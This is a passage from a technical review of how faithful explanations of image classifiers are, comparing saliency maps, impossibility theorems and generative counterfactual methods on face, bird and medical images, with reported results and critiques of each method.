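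However, retraining tests a new network instead of the one the maps were supposed to explain. Suppose a classifier recognises buses by the front wheel, and a map correctly marks it. After the researchers delete the front wheel from every image, the new network can learn to use the rear one. Its accuracy then barely falls, so the map looks useless even though it was correct. Retraining measures whether the marked pixels contain information that isn't available elsewhere in the image, not whether the original classifier used them.

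### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid this problem by controlling what the classifier learns to use. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes two networks trained on images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and the other learned to name the shape, so a faithful map should mark a different object for each. The ordinary gradient and guided backpropagation marked the correct object for each network, and their maps for a random network looked different from those for the trained ones.

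Guided backpropagation therefore passed a version of the test it had failed in 2018. In an image with only one object, a map of the edges looks much like a map of the evidence, but a second object makes it possible to tell the maps apart. The paper concludes that the randomisation tests depend on the choice of images and give no reason to prefer the ordinary gradient. This seems a fair criticism of rejecting a method for a single failure. But it doesn't justify using guided backpropagation on the original photographs, where its maps still contained almost no information about the network's weights. The planted objects were also easy to distinguish on a map because each had its own place in the image.

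### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses a map to work out how the output would respond if a feature changed, for example whether it would rise or fall. Their theorem applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the classifier is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

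Suppose a classifier f has one input, with f(0) = 0 at the baseline and f(2) = 1 at the actual input. Completeness requires the input's attribution score to be f(2) − f(0) = 1 whatever f does at other values, so the score doesn't show how f behaves there.

- If f(x) = x/2, a slightly larger input raises the output.
- If the output reaches 1 at x = 1 and stays there, as in the saturation example, a slightly larger input changes nothing.
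- If the output climbs to 1.5 at x = 1 and falls back to 1 at x = 2, a slightly larger input lowers it.

The attribution score is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. A larger heart may not raise the probability of cardiomegaly even if the heart region has a positive score, and the heart may still be relevant if the score is zero.

In their general theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test in which the user tries to distinguish two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution scores alone. In this example, specificity is the guaranteed chance of being right when the behaviour is rising, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance when it is falling. Someone who ignores the map and answers "falling" with probability q has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q, which add up to 1. The theorem proves that no way of reading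 a complete and linear map can guarantee better results than such guessing.

The theorem has two main premises. The first is that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, which is nearly always true of a black image. The second is that the classifier belongs to a family flexible enough to behave one way near the image and quite differently further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible because they can represent functions made of many linear pieces.

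Despite the theorem, the gradient still gives the right answer for very small changes, and most attribution methods work on linear classifiers. Grad-CAM is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Integrated gradients still gives the exact total difference from the baseline. Most importantly, the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every classifier in the family, and the methods might work better on the classifiers people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the methods also fail on average for a family of polynomial models, and by reporting failures on eight tabular and image datasets.

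They recommend asking a specific question and running the classifier many times on altered inputs. This supports using counterfactuals of some kind, since a counterfactual image is one such altered input. But one image shows how the classifier responds to only one change, and the theorem doesn't cover how to choose the changes or make them realistic.

Other impossibility results rely on correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. If two features carry the same information, equally good classifiers may rely on different ones. A ranking must then change from one classifier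 to the next, be wrong for some of them, or leave the two features unranked. This is a serious problem for claims about which features matter in general, but less so for a map that only has to describe one trained classifier.

### Why a high flip rate is not enough

A search for counterfactuals can reach a high flip rate by finding adversarial examples. For example, a classifier's score for cardiomegaly might fall steadily as the heart gets narrower, but also drop below the threshold for a few images that are almost identical to the original X-ray. A search for the closest image that flips the decision will find one of these instead of one with a narrower heart. Using a generator doesn't rule out all of these adversarial examples.

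Bender, Herrmann and colleagues designed the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) to smooth them away. It works as follows.

1. It trains a copy of the classifier to match the original's outputs on altered images, including adversarial examples and blends of two photographs. The copy also uses smoother functions inside the network, so its gradients vary less from one image to the next.
2. It follows the copy's gradient through a diffusion model, much as ACE does with the original classifier's gradient.
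3. After every step, it restores the original pixels outside the area of the main change. ACE does this only once, at the end.
4. If it has already found a counterfactual for the same image, it blocks the changes that one made, so that the next has to be different.
5. It stops when the original classifier changes its decision.

To evaluate the results, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues train a second classifier in the same way, but from a different random starting point. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip the second classifier's prediction. They reason that an image that exploits a quirk of one network's weights probably won't flip the other's prediction, whereas a real change to a smile should flip both.

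The tests compared SCE with ACE, DiME and FastDiME, a faster version of DiME. Two tests used celebrity photographs with a copyright tag pasted in so that it correlated with smiling, which gave the classifier a shortcut. Another used artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. The correct label depended on the square's brightness, but the background was usually bright when the square was, and the classifier learned to use the background. The medical test used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which all the tumours came from one hospital and all the healthy samples from another.

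Each cell in the table gives the flip rate and then the non-adversarial rate, in percent.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100 / 91.0 | 100 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100 |
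| Smile with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 3.4 / 100 | 31.9 / 28.4 | 24.0 / 36.7 | 100 / 96.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 56.5 / 29.2 | 93.0 / 44.6 | 77.5 / 60.0 | 53.0 / 100 |

The results for the copyright tag and the ResNet-18 show how misleading the flip rate can be. DiME flipped 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of those flips, or 11% of all the images it tried, also worked on the copy. SCE flipped 94%, and all of its flips worked on the copy.

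SCE's advantage is smaller elsewhere. With the vision transformer, it flipped both networks for about 43% of images, compared with 32% for ACE. On Camelyon17, SCE flipped only 53% of the images, but all of those flips transferred. FastDiME flipped both networks for 47%. For the ordinary smile classifier, ACE and DiME did better than SCE. SCE had the highest non-adversarial rate in four of the six tests (the paper counts five). ACE's 100% non-adversarial rate on the squares means little because it flipped only 3.4% of them.

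A flip can transfer even when the counterfactual changes a minor feature and misses the main one. To detect this, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues calculate a dominant rate. When two features conflict, they measure how often the classifier follows the stronger one and how often the counterfactuals change that feature rather than the other, then divide the second figure by the first. If the classifier follows the background 90% of the time but the background changes in only 45% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 50%.

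On the squares, the dominant rate was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME. The older methods largely missed the background, the feature the classifier mainly used. On Camelyon17, SCE and FastDiME both scored about 65%. With the copyright tag and the ResNet-18, FastDiME scored higher than SCE (87% against 82%), even though few of its flips transferred. A rate above 100% means that the counterfactuals change the stronger feature too often. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) replaced the measure with one that also penalises this.

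Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also tested SCE on the squares with one part removed at a time. Without the diffusion model, the non-adversarial rate fell from 96% to 41%. Without the smoothed copy, SCE flipped only 2% of the images, so smoothing also seems to help the search find any counterfactual at all.

### Repairing the classifier as a test

If a counterfactual correctly shows that a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag, developers should be able to use it to remove that reliance. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) describe a method in which a teacher compares each counterfactual with the original image. The counterfactual keeps the original label if only the tag has changed, and gets the opposite label if the smile has changed. The classifier then trains on the counterfactuals as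 well as the original images. The teacher can be a person, but in most of the experiments it is another classifier, trained on data without the shortcut.

The gain is the share of errors that this removes:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before).

Accuracy is measured on test images in which the shortcut no longer helps. An improvement from 60% to 80%, for instance, is a gain of 50%, because it halves the error rate.

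In Bender, Herrmann and colleagues' tests with the copyright tag and the ResNet-18, SCE had a gain of 70%, ACE 38%, FastDiME 8% and DiME 3%. With the vision transformer, SCE's gain fell to 31%, ACE's to 16% and the others' to about zero. On Camelyon17, SCE's gain was 22%, not far above FastDiME's 16%, and DiME's counterfactuals made the classifier slightly worse.

The improvement depends on the teacher's answers, not just on having more images. When Bender, Delzer and colleagues used a teacher that answered at random, the accuracy of the classifier for the squares fell to chance. On Camelyon17, accuracy stayed at 55.3% with extra images from the same diffusion model but no counterfactuals or teacher, and rose to 78.7% with SCE's counterfactuals.

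In the same study, the rival method RR-ClArC did slightly better on Camelyon17, at 81.3%, but worse on the other four datasets. RR-ClArC is designed to reduce a classifier's response to a known shortcut, and it comes from research that uses attribution maps to find shortcuts. In this study, however, the researchers specified which images contained the shortcut, so the result is not evidence that an attribution map would have found it.

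Bender, Kunz and colleagues also used planted features to test DiDAE, their method that edits one concept at a time. They trained a classifier to detect the number 128 in pictures containing several numbers, with 713 planted as a shortcut. Out of about 1,000 possible concepts, DiDAE ranked 128 and 713 at the top, and no other concept produced a flipped decision that passed its check. For the fireboat classifier with the planted water jet, retraining raised accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. The improvement came mostly where the shortcut had caused errors, which is good evidence that the counterfactuals had identified the real problem. In both tests, however, the planted feature had its own entry in the list of concepts.

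### Testing the tests

Some adversarial patterns fool every network trained on the same data, and the non-adversarial rate can't detect them because they transfer to the copy just as a real change would. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that such measures are "structurally blind" to these patterns. When they retested SCE on the blond-hair classifier, 96.5% of its flips transferred, but many of the pictures in a random sample contained masks and textures that don't belong on a face. DiDAE's flips transferred less often (82.7%), but its gain was higher (35.5%, compared with 23.4% for SCE).

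Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gain, because retraining on edits with no visible meaning cannot improve the classifier. But a few good counterfactuals can be enough to produce a high gain. In their experiments with the squares, DiME produced a transferable flip for only 8% of the images and still had a gain of 69%. The earlier study had measured DiME's gain on the squares at 9%, which suggests that the result depends heavily on how the retraining is set up. The gain also depends on the teacher. On blond hair, it was 32.7% when an artificial teacher judged each counterfactual and 20.9% when a person judged whole groups at once.

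Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, tried a simpler test. They blurred each counterfactual slightly, to destroy any faint adversarial pattern, and checked whether the classifier still gave the new answer. This worked to some extent on handwritten digits, where blurring reduced the success rate of an ordinary adversarial attack from 100% to 74%. On pictures of blood cells, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without the blur. The test also failed to detect a problem with their own method, Mirror-CFE, whose smallest edits to blood cells scored 99% after blurring even though the paper describes an example of these edits as adversarial.

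Mirror-CFE is designed to be faithful to the classifier. Like an invertible network, it works with the classifier's own features instead of a separate latent space. It treats the decision boundary between two classes as a mirror and moves the image's features in a straight line towards their reflection on the other side. Halfway along, the two classes are equally likely, and at the reflection their probabilities have swapped. A decoder turns each point on the line into a picture. The features at each point determine what the classifier's probabilities should be, so one can test faithfulness by running the classifier on the picture and comparing the results. Chowdhury and colleagues report this measure only for Mirror-CFE, so it doesn't show whether the method is more faithful than others.

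### Should an explanation leave out adversarial sensitivity?

All of these tests treat an adversarial flip as a bad explanation, but it may be an accurate one if Andrew Ilyas and colleagues are right about adversarial examples. SCE searches with a copy of the classifier that it has made less sensitive to adversarial changes, so its explanations may describe the copy better than the original.

Supporters of smoothing can reply that a tiny dip in the score is weak evidence of how the classifier behaves on other images. A doctor who wants to know what the classifier generally relies on in an X-ray learns nothing from a pattern that works on only one image and one set of weights. Smoothing also affects which counterfactuals SCE finds, but each successful one still changes the original classifier's decision, because SCE stops only when that happens.

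This reply is convincing for individual images but not for the classifier as a whole. SCE can accurately identify one thing that changes the decision without revealing that the classifier is extremely easy to fool. In the copyright-tag test, DiME flipped 88.5% of the images, mostly with changes that had no effect on the copy. This is a poor explanation of what the classifier has learned about smiling, but it may be the most important result in the table for someone deciding whether to trust the classifier in a hospital or a car.

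The non-adversarial rate doesn't settle the dispute either, because it measures whether two networks agree. An invisible pattern passes if both networks respond to it, while a response peculiar to the original classifier fails, even if that response is real. The comparison also probably favours SCE, which searches with one distilled copy and is evaluated with another, whereas ACE and DiME use only the original. It would be more informative to report separately how easily small, invisible changes flip the classifier and which visible changes flip it. Attribution maps raise a similar issue. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, which makes the map easier to read but hides how much the gradient varies.

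### The one direct comparison

Cohen and colleagues used 40 chest X-rays to run the same faithfulness test on a counterfactual method, Latent Shift, and on attribution maps from input gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients. Latent Shift produces a series of X-rays rather than a map, so for each pixel they took the largest difference between the autoencoder's unaltered reconstruction and any of the shifted images. They then randomised the classifier layer by layer, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, and measured how quickly each method's map lost its correlation with the original map.

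The Latent Shift map lost its correlation fastest. Guided backpropagation again produced very similar maps even when much of the network was random. Cohen and colleagues found much the same pattern for the other diseases they tested.

This is fairly weak evidence in favour of counterfactuals. The study left out all the covering methods and Grad-CAM, which had passed the test in 2018. Cohen and colleagues also took absolute values of every map, because the Latent Shift map has no negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues had found that integrated gradients looks much worse on this version of the test than on the one that keeps the signs. Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the classifier's weights. The Latent Shift map can still include pixels that the classifier ignores, because it is a difference map.

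## How much of a counterfactual comes from the generator

Kelly and colleagues object that generative counterfactuals explain one black box with another. This matters because either the classifier or the generator could be responsible for a change in the picture. Suppose a classifier finds no tumour in a brain scan, and the counterfactual, which it labels "tumour", has a new bright spot. The classifier might be responding to the spot, but the generator might also have added it because scans with tumours usually have one, or it might be an accident of how the search ran. Kelly and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell these apart, and that a very realistic picture can make it harder because it may obscure the evidence the classifier used. Researchers who use generators share some of this concern. Cohen and colleagues, for example, cite earlier work in which neural networks hallucinated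 features in medical images.

The complaint covers at least three different faults. For an X-ray of an enlarged heart, they would look like this:

- The generator can't draw a feature that the classifier uses. The counterfactual shows only the heart changing, although the classifier also relies on a fine texture in the lungs.
- The generator changes other features along with the relevant one, because they went together in its training images. The heart gets narrower and a pacemaker disappears, although the classifier ignores pacemakers.
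- The generator exaggerates. The heart shrinks to half its width when a slight narrowing would have changed the decision, or features that should have stayed the same become more pronounced.

A low flip rate can mean that the generator is missing something. The flip rate can't reveal unnecessary changes, because an image with one relevant change and ten irrelevant ones flips the decision just as well as an image with only the relevant change.

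### What a decoder lets through

Latent Shift, Cohen and colleagues' single-step method, is simple enough to show how a generator can leave a feature out. It moves the latent numbers z by λ times the gradient of f(D(z)), where f is the classifier and D the decoder. By the chain rule, this gradient is Jᵀ∇f. Here ∇f is the classifier's gradient with respect to the pixels. J, the decoder's Jacobian, is a matrix with a row for each pixel and a column for each latent number, and its entries give the change in a pixel when a latent number increases slightly. A small latent step Δz changes the image by about J · Δz, so the picture changes by

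Δx ≈ J · (λJᵀ∇f) = λJJᵀ∇f.

Editing the pixels directly would change the image by λ∇f. The decoder adds the factor JJᵀ, which doesn't depend on the classifier at all.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the decoder has one latent number. If ∇f = (1, 3), the classifier is three times as sensitive to the second pixel as to the first. If J = (1, 0)ᵀ, the decoder can change only the first. Then Jᵀ∇f = 1 · 1 + 0 · 3 = 1, and the image changes by λ(1, 0). The second pixel doesn't change, so a viewer would conclude that it doesn't matter. The score rises by λ, whereas a direct edit with the same λ would have raised it by λ(1² + 3²) = 10λ. The explanation therefore leaves out nine tenths of the classifier's response. The counterfactual can still flip the decision if λ is large enough, so a high flip rate doesn't show that the explanation includes every pixel the classifier relies on.

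The multiplication that filters out adversarial noise also removes anything else the decoder can't produce, which may include faint signs of disease. A generator that filters out more noise is therefore more likely to hide features the classifier relies on.

The same formula can produce the other two faults. If J = (1, 1)ᵀ, the decoder always changes both pixels together, so the image changes by λ(1, 1) even when the classifier ignores the second pixel and ∇f = (1, 0). Exaggeration can occur when each pixel has its own latent number but the first pixel responds three times as strongly to its number as the second does, so J = diag(3, 1). If the classifier is equally sensitive to both pixels, with ∇f = (1, 1), the image changes by λ(9, 1), and the first pixel seems nine times as important.

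All of this holds only for small steps. Methods that take many steps recompute J and ∇f at each step, and the decoder may later be able to change a feature it couldn't change at the start. But every image along the way is still one the decoder can produce.

### Features the generator leaves out

Running the classifier on the autoencoder's reconstruction, before making any change, can reveal missing features. Cohen and colleagues did this with 500 X-rays for each combination of classifier, finding and label. Reconstruction alone lowered the classifier's prediction by an average of 0.12 for X-rays with the finding and 0.04 for those without it. They concluded that the autoencoder seems to remove some of the features that cause high predictions. For cardiomegaly, the average prediction fell from 0.53 to 0.40 with one classifier and from 0.70 to 0.50 with another, but only from 0.60 to 0.57 with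 a third. The autoencoder was the same each time, so the classifiers seem to differ in how much they use the detail it loses. These drops are substantial compared with the 30% fall in the prediction that the method's videos are meant to show.

Cohen and colleagues also varied the size of the autoencoder's bottleneck (how many latent variables it has) while keeping the classifier, the X-ray and the method the same. As the bottleneck shrank, the counterfactuals went from showing spotty changes to showing a heart that grew and shrank, and finally to images without ribs. A smaller bottleneck gives J fewer columns, so less of the classifier's gradient gets through. The explanation of a single decision therefore depended on a setting unrelated to the classifier.

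Cohen and colleagues also had no good independent way to choose the bottleneck size. Larger bottlenecks reconstructed the X-rays more accurately, and the researchers report that the resulting maps overlapped more with experts' boxes, although an appendix based on ten images shows no strong trend. But larger bottlenecks also produced worse-looking videos, with changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. The researchers settled on 4,608 latent numbers, apparently largely by eye. Doctors would expect a cardiomegaly classifier to respond to heart size, so choosing by eye favours generators that show the heart changing size. If the classifier really used scattered cues, the spottier videos from larger bottlenecks would have been more accurate.

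The obvious remedy is to involve the classifier in training the generator, and *GANterfactual* tests this directly. Its method builds on CycleGAN, which trains two generators together. Here G turns healthy X-rays into X-rays with pneumonia, and F does the reverse. Each has its own discriminator. A cycle loss penalises differences between an image and its copy after translation there and back, and an identity loss penalises changes to images that already belong to the target class. None of this involves the classifier, so an ordinary CycleGAN learns how the two groups of training images differ. Mertes and colleagues point out that its images would therefore explain a perfect classifier at best. They might not explain even a perfect classifier, since it can get every answer right without using all the features that separate the classes.

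They therefore add a term for the classifier:

L_counter = E‖C(G(x)) − (0, 1)‖² + E‖C(F(y)) − (1, 0)‖².

C gives the classifier's probabilities for "healthy" and "pneumonia", x is a healthy X-ray, y is one with pneumonia, and E is the average over the training images. With the weights they used, the full loss is

L = L_GAN(G) + L_GAN(F) + 10 · L_cycle + L_identity + L_counter.

If the classifier gives a translated healthy X-ray 0.9 for "healthy" and 0.1 for "pneumonia", the new term is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. At 0.49 and 0.51 the decision has flipped, but the term is still 0.48, so training pushes the image well past the decision boundary. Mertes and colleagues exaggerated the images deliberately, to make them very expressive for people without medical training. They note that a target such as (0.49, 0.51) would keep the images closer to the boundary.

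On 2,972 test X-rays, the ordinary CycleGAN changed the classifier's decision 37.75% of the time, and the version with the classifier loss changed it 94.68% of the time. The share rose from 34.58% to 99.77% for healthy X-rays and from 42.43% to 87.19% for X-rays with pneumonia. The classifier was 91.7% accurate on real X-rays, so it would have recognised most real examples of the target class. The ordinary CycleGAN's images must therefore have lacked much of what the classifier responds to. But the result doesn't show that the added features mean anything to a person, because a generator trained against a classifier can also learn to add an adversarial pattern to every image. Mertes and colleagues say that this test was not meant to measure how good the explanations are.

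*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) treats independence from the classifier as an advantage. The method takes two sets of medical images, such as healthy people and patients, and separates the factors common to both from those specific to each. It makes a counterfactual by swapping only the specific factors. He and Gori argue that this makes the images less sensitive to a classifier's biases, such as its reliance on shortcuts. This lower sensitivity is useful for studying a disease, but a developer who wants to find a classifier's shortcuts needs images that reflect them.

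Training the generator with the classifier matters more for some images than for others. *Explaining in Style* compares StylEx with a version that uses an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. The table gives the share of 1,000 images whose classification flipped after changes to at most ten style coordinates.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with the classifier |
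|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

Training the generator with the classifier made almost no difference on faces. A generator has to learn glasses, hair and beards to produce a convincing face, and these seem to be enough to change the decisions of such classifiers. The training was essential for retinas, because the ordinary generator drew only healthy ones. Lang and colleagues explain that signs of disease on leaves and retinas are subtle and confined to small areas, so a generator trained without the classifier tends to miss them. Good results on celebrity photographs, which many of the newer methods rely on, are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on medical images. The ordinary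 generator lacked both the classifier loss and the classifier's output as an input, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

### Correlated and exaggerated changes

Involving the classifier makes the relevant feature more likely to appear in the picture, but other features can still change, and some training methods encourage this. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, studied generators that simulate a change in a patient, such as how a woman's chest X-ray would look if she were a man. Developers often train such generators with auxiliary classifiers that check whether the requested change took place. Xia and colleagues found that attributes unrelated to the request changed as well, and called this attribute amplification. For example, changing the patient's sex in the picture can also change the signs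 of fluid around the lungs, even though sex has no effect on fluid in the causal diagram they assume.

They traced the problem to hard labels, which record an attribute as either present or absent. If an auxiliary classifier gives the original X-ray a probability of 0.7 for fluid and the label is 1, the usual loss for fluid is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. While learning to change the patient's sex, the generator can reduce this loss by making the fluid more obvious. With a soft label of 0.7, making the fluid more obvious increases the loss. Fine-tuning with soft labels substantially reduced the amplification on a large set of chest X-rays, and the requested changes remained effective.

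Diffusion models can amplify attributes for a different reason. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, examined a common technique for making a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. It draws images x from

p_ω(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)^ω,

where c lists the attributes the image should have and ω is the strength of the guidance. The list contains the attribute the user wants to change, but also those that should stay the same, and ω strengthens them all. For example, take two candidate images that are equally good except that the patient's recorded race is recognisable with a probability of 0.95 in one and 0.8 in the other. With ω = 1, the model favours the first by a factor of 0.95/0.8, or 1.19. With ω = 3 the factor is 1.19 cubed, or about 1.67. The model would tend to make race more obvious even if the user had asked only for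 a change of sex.

They solve this by giving each group of attributes its own ω, so that the guidance strengthens only what the user wants to change. This reduced unintended changes in both everyday and medical images, and it doesn't require retraining the diffusion model for each new grouping. But someone has to supply the attributes and say which of them the change should affect. The formula also assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image.

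Both studies simulate patients rather than explain classifiers, so they don't show how often amplification distorts explanations. The same pressure probably exists in methods that train with extreme targets, such as *GANterfactual*. Unrelated changes also matter more in an explanation, because a viewer may take a change in the background, for example, as a reason for the classifier's decision.

Measuring how similar the counterfactual is to the original doesn't reliably catch these changes. According to *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models*, similarity measures often favour images that have barely changed, because they don't account for the size or direction of the intended change. One alternative is to run separate classifiers on both images and check whether, for example, the patient's apparent sex has changed, but this works only for attributes that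 someone has thought to label.

### Copying from real images

Some researchers avoid the problem by doing without a generator. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, start with the image to explain, I, and a real image I′ that the classifier assigns to a different class. They split the classifier into a first part φ, which turns an image into a grid of features, and a second part, which makes the decision from the grid. Then they copy cells from one grid to the other:

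φ(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ φ(I) + a ∘ Pφ(I′).

P rearranges the cells of the second grid, so that a cell can go to any position, and a is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 for the rest. The symbol ∘ means multiplying each cell by the corresponding entry of a. The method aims to change the decision with as few replacements as possible. Testing every combination would take too long, so it makes one replacement at a time, each time picking the one that most raises the probability of the other class, until the decision changes. For bird photographs the grid is 7 by 7, so there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible replacements at each step.

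This took 2.67 replacements on average for handwritten digits. For birds it took 7.4 when the other species was random and 5.3 when it was a similar one. The location of the best replacement depended less on which photograph of the other species was used than on the species itself. When Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same species, the best replacement was in the same place in the original 78% of the time. When they changed the species, this fell to 42%. A drop is desirable here, because an explanation of "why this bird and not that one" should depend on the other species.

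Goyal and colleagues describe the method as faithful by design, since the explanation comes directly from the classifier. This is true in that the classifier's second part does give the new answer for the mixed grid. But there may be no image that would produce such a grid, so the test can be as unrealistic as covering part of a photograph with a black square. I* also isn't a picture. Goyal and colleagues pasted the corresponding regions together to illustrate it, and some of the results made little sense, including one in which a bird's head had been replaced by another bird's legs.

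Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, found that such mismatches are common. When they ran Goyal and colleagues' method on bird photographs until the decision changed, only 8.3% of the replacements swapped matching body parts. They changed the method to favour pairs of cells that another network scores as similar, so that a beak is more likely to replace a beak, and to allow copying from several photographs of the other species. Together these changes raised the share of matching replacements to 35.3% and lowered the average number of replacements from 5.5 to 3.9.

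The reduction came from the additional photographs. With a single photograph, favouring matching parts increased the number of replacements from 5.5 to 6.8. Some of the changes that alter the classifier's answer with the fewest replacements therefore make no sense to a person, and the restriction keeps them out of the explanation. Vandenhende and colleagues reply that their explanations remain faithful because the additional network never affects the classifier's answer, but it does affect which of the many possible explanations the user sees. It is also another neural network, so the objection to generators applies to it in a weaker form.

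*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes a newer method that modifies a numerical representation shared by images and text, and reports which concepts drove the decision. The method avoids the visual artefacts and failed images of generative methods, but its explanation depends on the network that produces the representation and on the concepts the method extracts.

### Kelly and colleagues' comparison

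Kelly and colleagues' own method copies only pixel values. It needs a reference set of images that the classifier labels "diseased". ReX finds in advance the pixels in each image that are enough to produce that label. Given an image that the classifier labels "healthy", the method works as follows.

1. It finds the reference image with the smallest pixel-by-pixel distance from the healthy one.
2. It takes the pixel values from that image's ReX explanation, removes duplicates and sorts them.
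3. It marks out a small rectangle on the healthy image, centred where the explanation was in the diseased one. A doctor can choose a different place.
4. It moves each pixel value in the rectangle one step towards the closest value on the list, and runs the classifier.
5. If the label hasn't changed, it takes larger steps until the image is too far from the original, and then tries a larger rectangle.
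6. Once the label changes, it smooths the outline of the edited area.

The method needs no training, and it gives the same result every time. Someone can also trace every edit to a particular reference image.

Kelly and colleagues tested it on two classifiers that others had trained, one to detect tumours in brain scans and the other to detect malignant skin lesions. They used all the test images that the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not, which came to 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. For comparison, they trained *GANterfactual* and a diffusion method called MoPaDi on the same data with default settings. They counted a counterfactual as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a certain distance of the original. They varied this limit, up to the distance that 99% of image pairs in the dataset fall within.

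Kelly and colleagues' method did best with ReX's complete explanations, the pixel sets that are both sufficient and necessary. It succeeded on 85% of the brain scans with a limit of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, and on 67% of the skin images with a limit of 0.48. The GAN changed the label of most brain scans, but when Kelly and colleagues measured distance directly in pixel values, none of its pictures stayed within even the maximum limit, meaning each was further from its original than nearly all pairs of different scans are from each other. The diffusion model's successful brain scans were also much further from the originals than their method's, and some of its pictures showed a completely different sample. On the skin images, both generators had higher success rates when the limit was loose, as did pasting in the complete explanation from the reference image, which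 could replace the entire lesion.

They then measured how much the counterfactuals differed from one another. Those from their own method differed about as much as the original images did. The GAN's were far more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned to turn every image into much the same picture. The diffusion model's skin images also tended to be more alike than the originals, but its brain scans differed more.

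The GAN's result is quite strong evidence that the generator contaminated the counterfactuals. If every patient gets nearly the same counterfactual, most of what it shows can't be specific to that patient's scan. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have contributed, since a classifier that relies on a simple shortcut would reward a generator for using it every time. The generators also had little training data. The brain scans came from 110 patients, 80% of them in the training set, whereas Mertes and colleagues trained *GANterfactual* on 10,403 X-rays from different patients. Small datasets are common in medicine, so the comparison is relevant there, but it is weak evidence about generators trained on plenty of images.

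This is much weaker evidence that Kelly and colleagues' explanations are more faithful. They count an image as successful if it flips the decision and stays close to the original, and adversarial examples do both extremely well. They didn't check whether their counterfactuals also change a second classifier's answer. A typical adversarial pattern seems unlikely, because their method takes the new pixel values from a real image and doesn't use the classifier's gradient to adjust each pixel. But it takes them as a sorted list, which loses their arrangement. The values alone may be enough if a tumour differs from healthy tissue mainly in brightness. If the classifier responds to a texture or an irregular border, however, the list doesn't contain that feature, and the method may change the label for some other reason.

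The edits also need not look like disease. Kelly and colleagues accept this because they aim to audit the classifier, and a developer should know if a slightly brighter rectangle is enough to produce the label "tumour". A doctor who wants to know what the classifier has learned about real tumours would learn less from such an image. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find these images useful.

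The method has its own assumptions in place of a generator's. It can use only pixel values from the reference set, so if a rare kind of tumour is missing there, the search can't include it. Like ReX, it depends on how the classifier responds to partly covered images. These assumptions are at least easier to inspect than a generator's, since anyone can look through the reference images and change the rectangle. The experiments covered only changes from healthy to diseased. The opposite direction would be harder, because there may be no particular set of pixels that makes a scan look healthy.

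### What the remedies leave unsolved

Training the generator with the classifier is the best-tested remedy for missing features, as the results for pneumonia and retinas show, but it does not separate features that always occur together. If every enlarged heart in the training data comes with a pacemaker, a generator can satisfy the classifier loss by changing both. Each new classifier also needs a newly trained generator, as with StylEx. *LeapFactual* (2025) adds that such generators need careful design to preserve information from the classifier during training. Searching the latent space of an existing generator avoids training a new one, but the search can stall when the gradient becomes very small in either network. In the formula for Latent Shift, Jᵀ∇f is then close to zero and the image hardly changes, however strongly the classifier depends on the feature.

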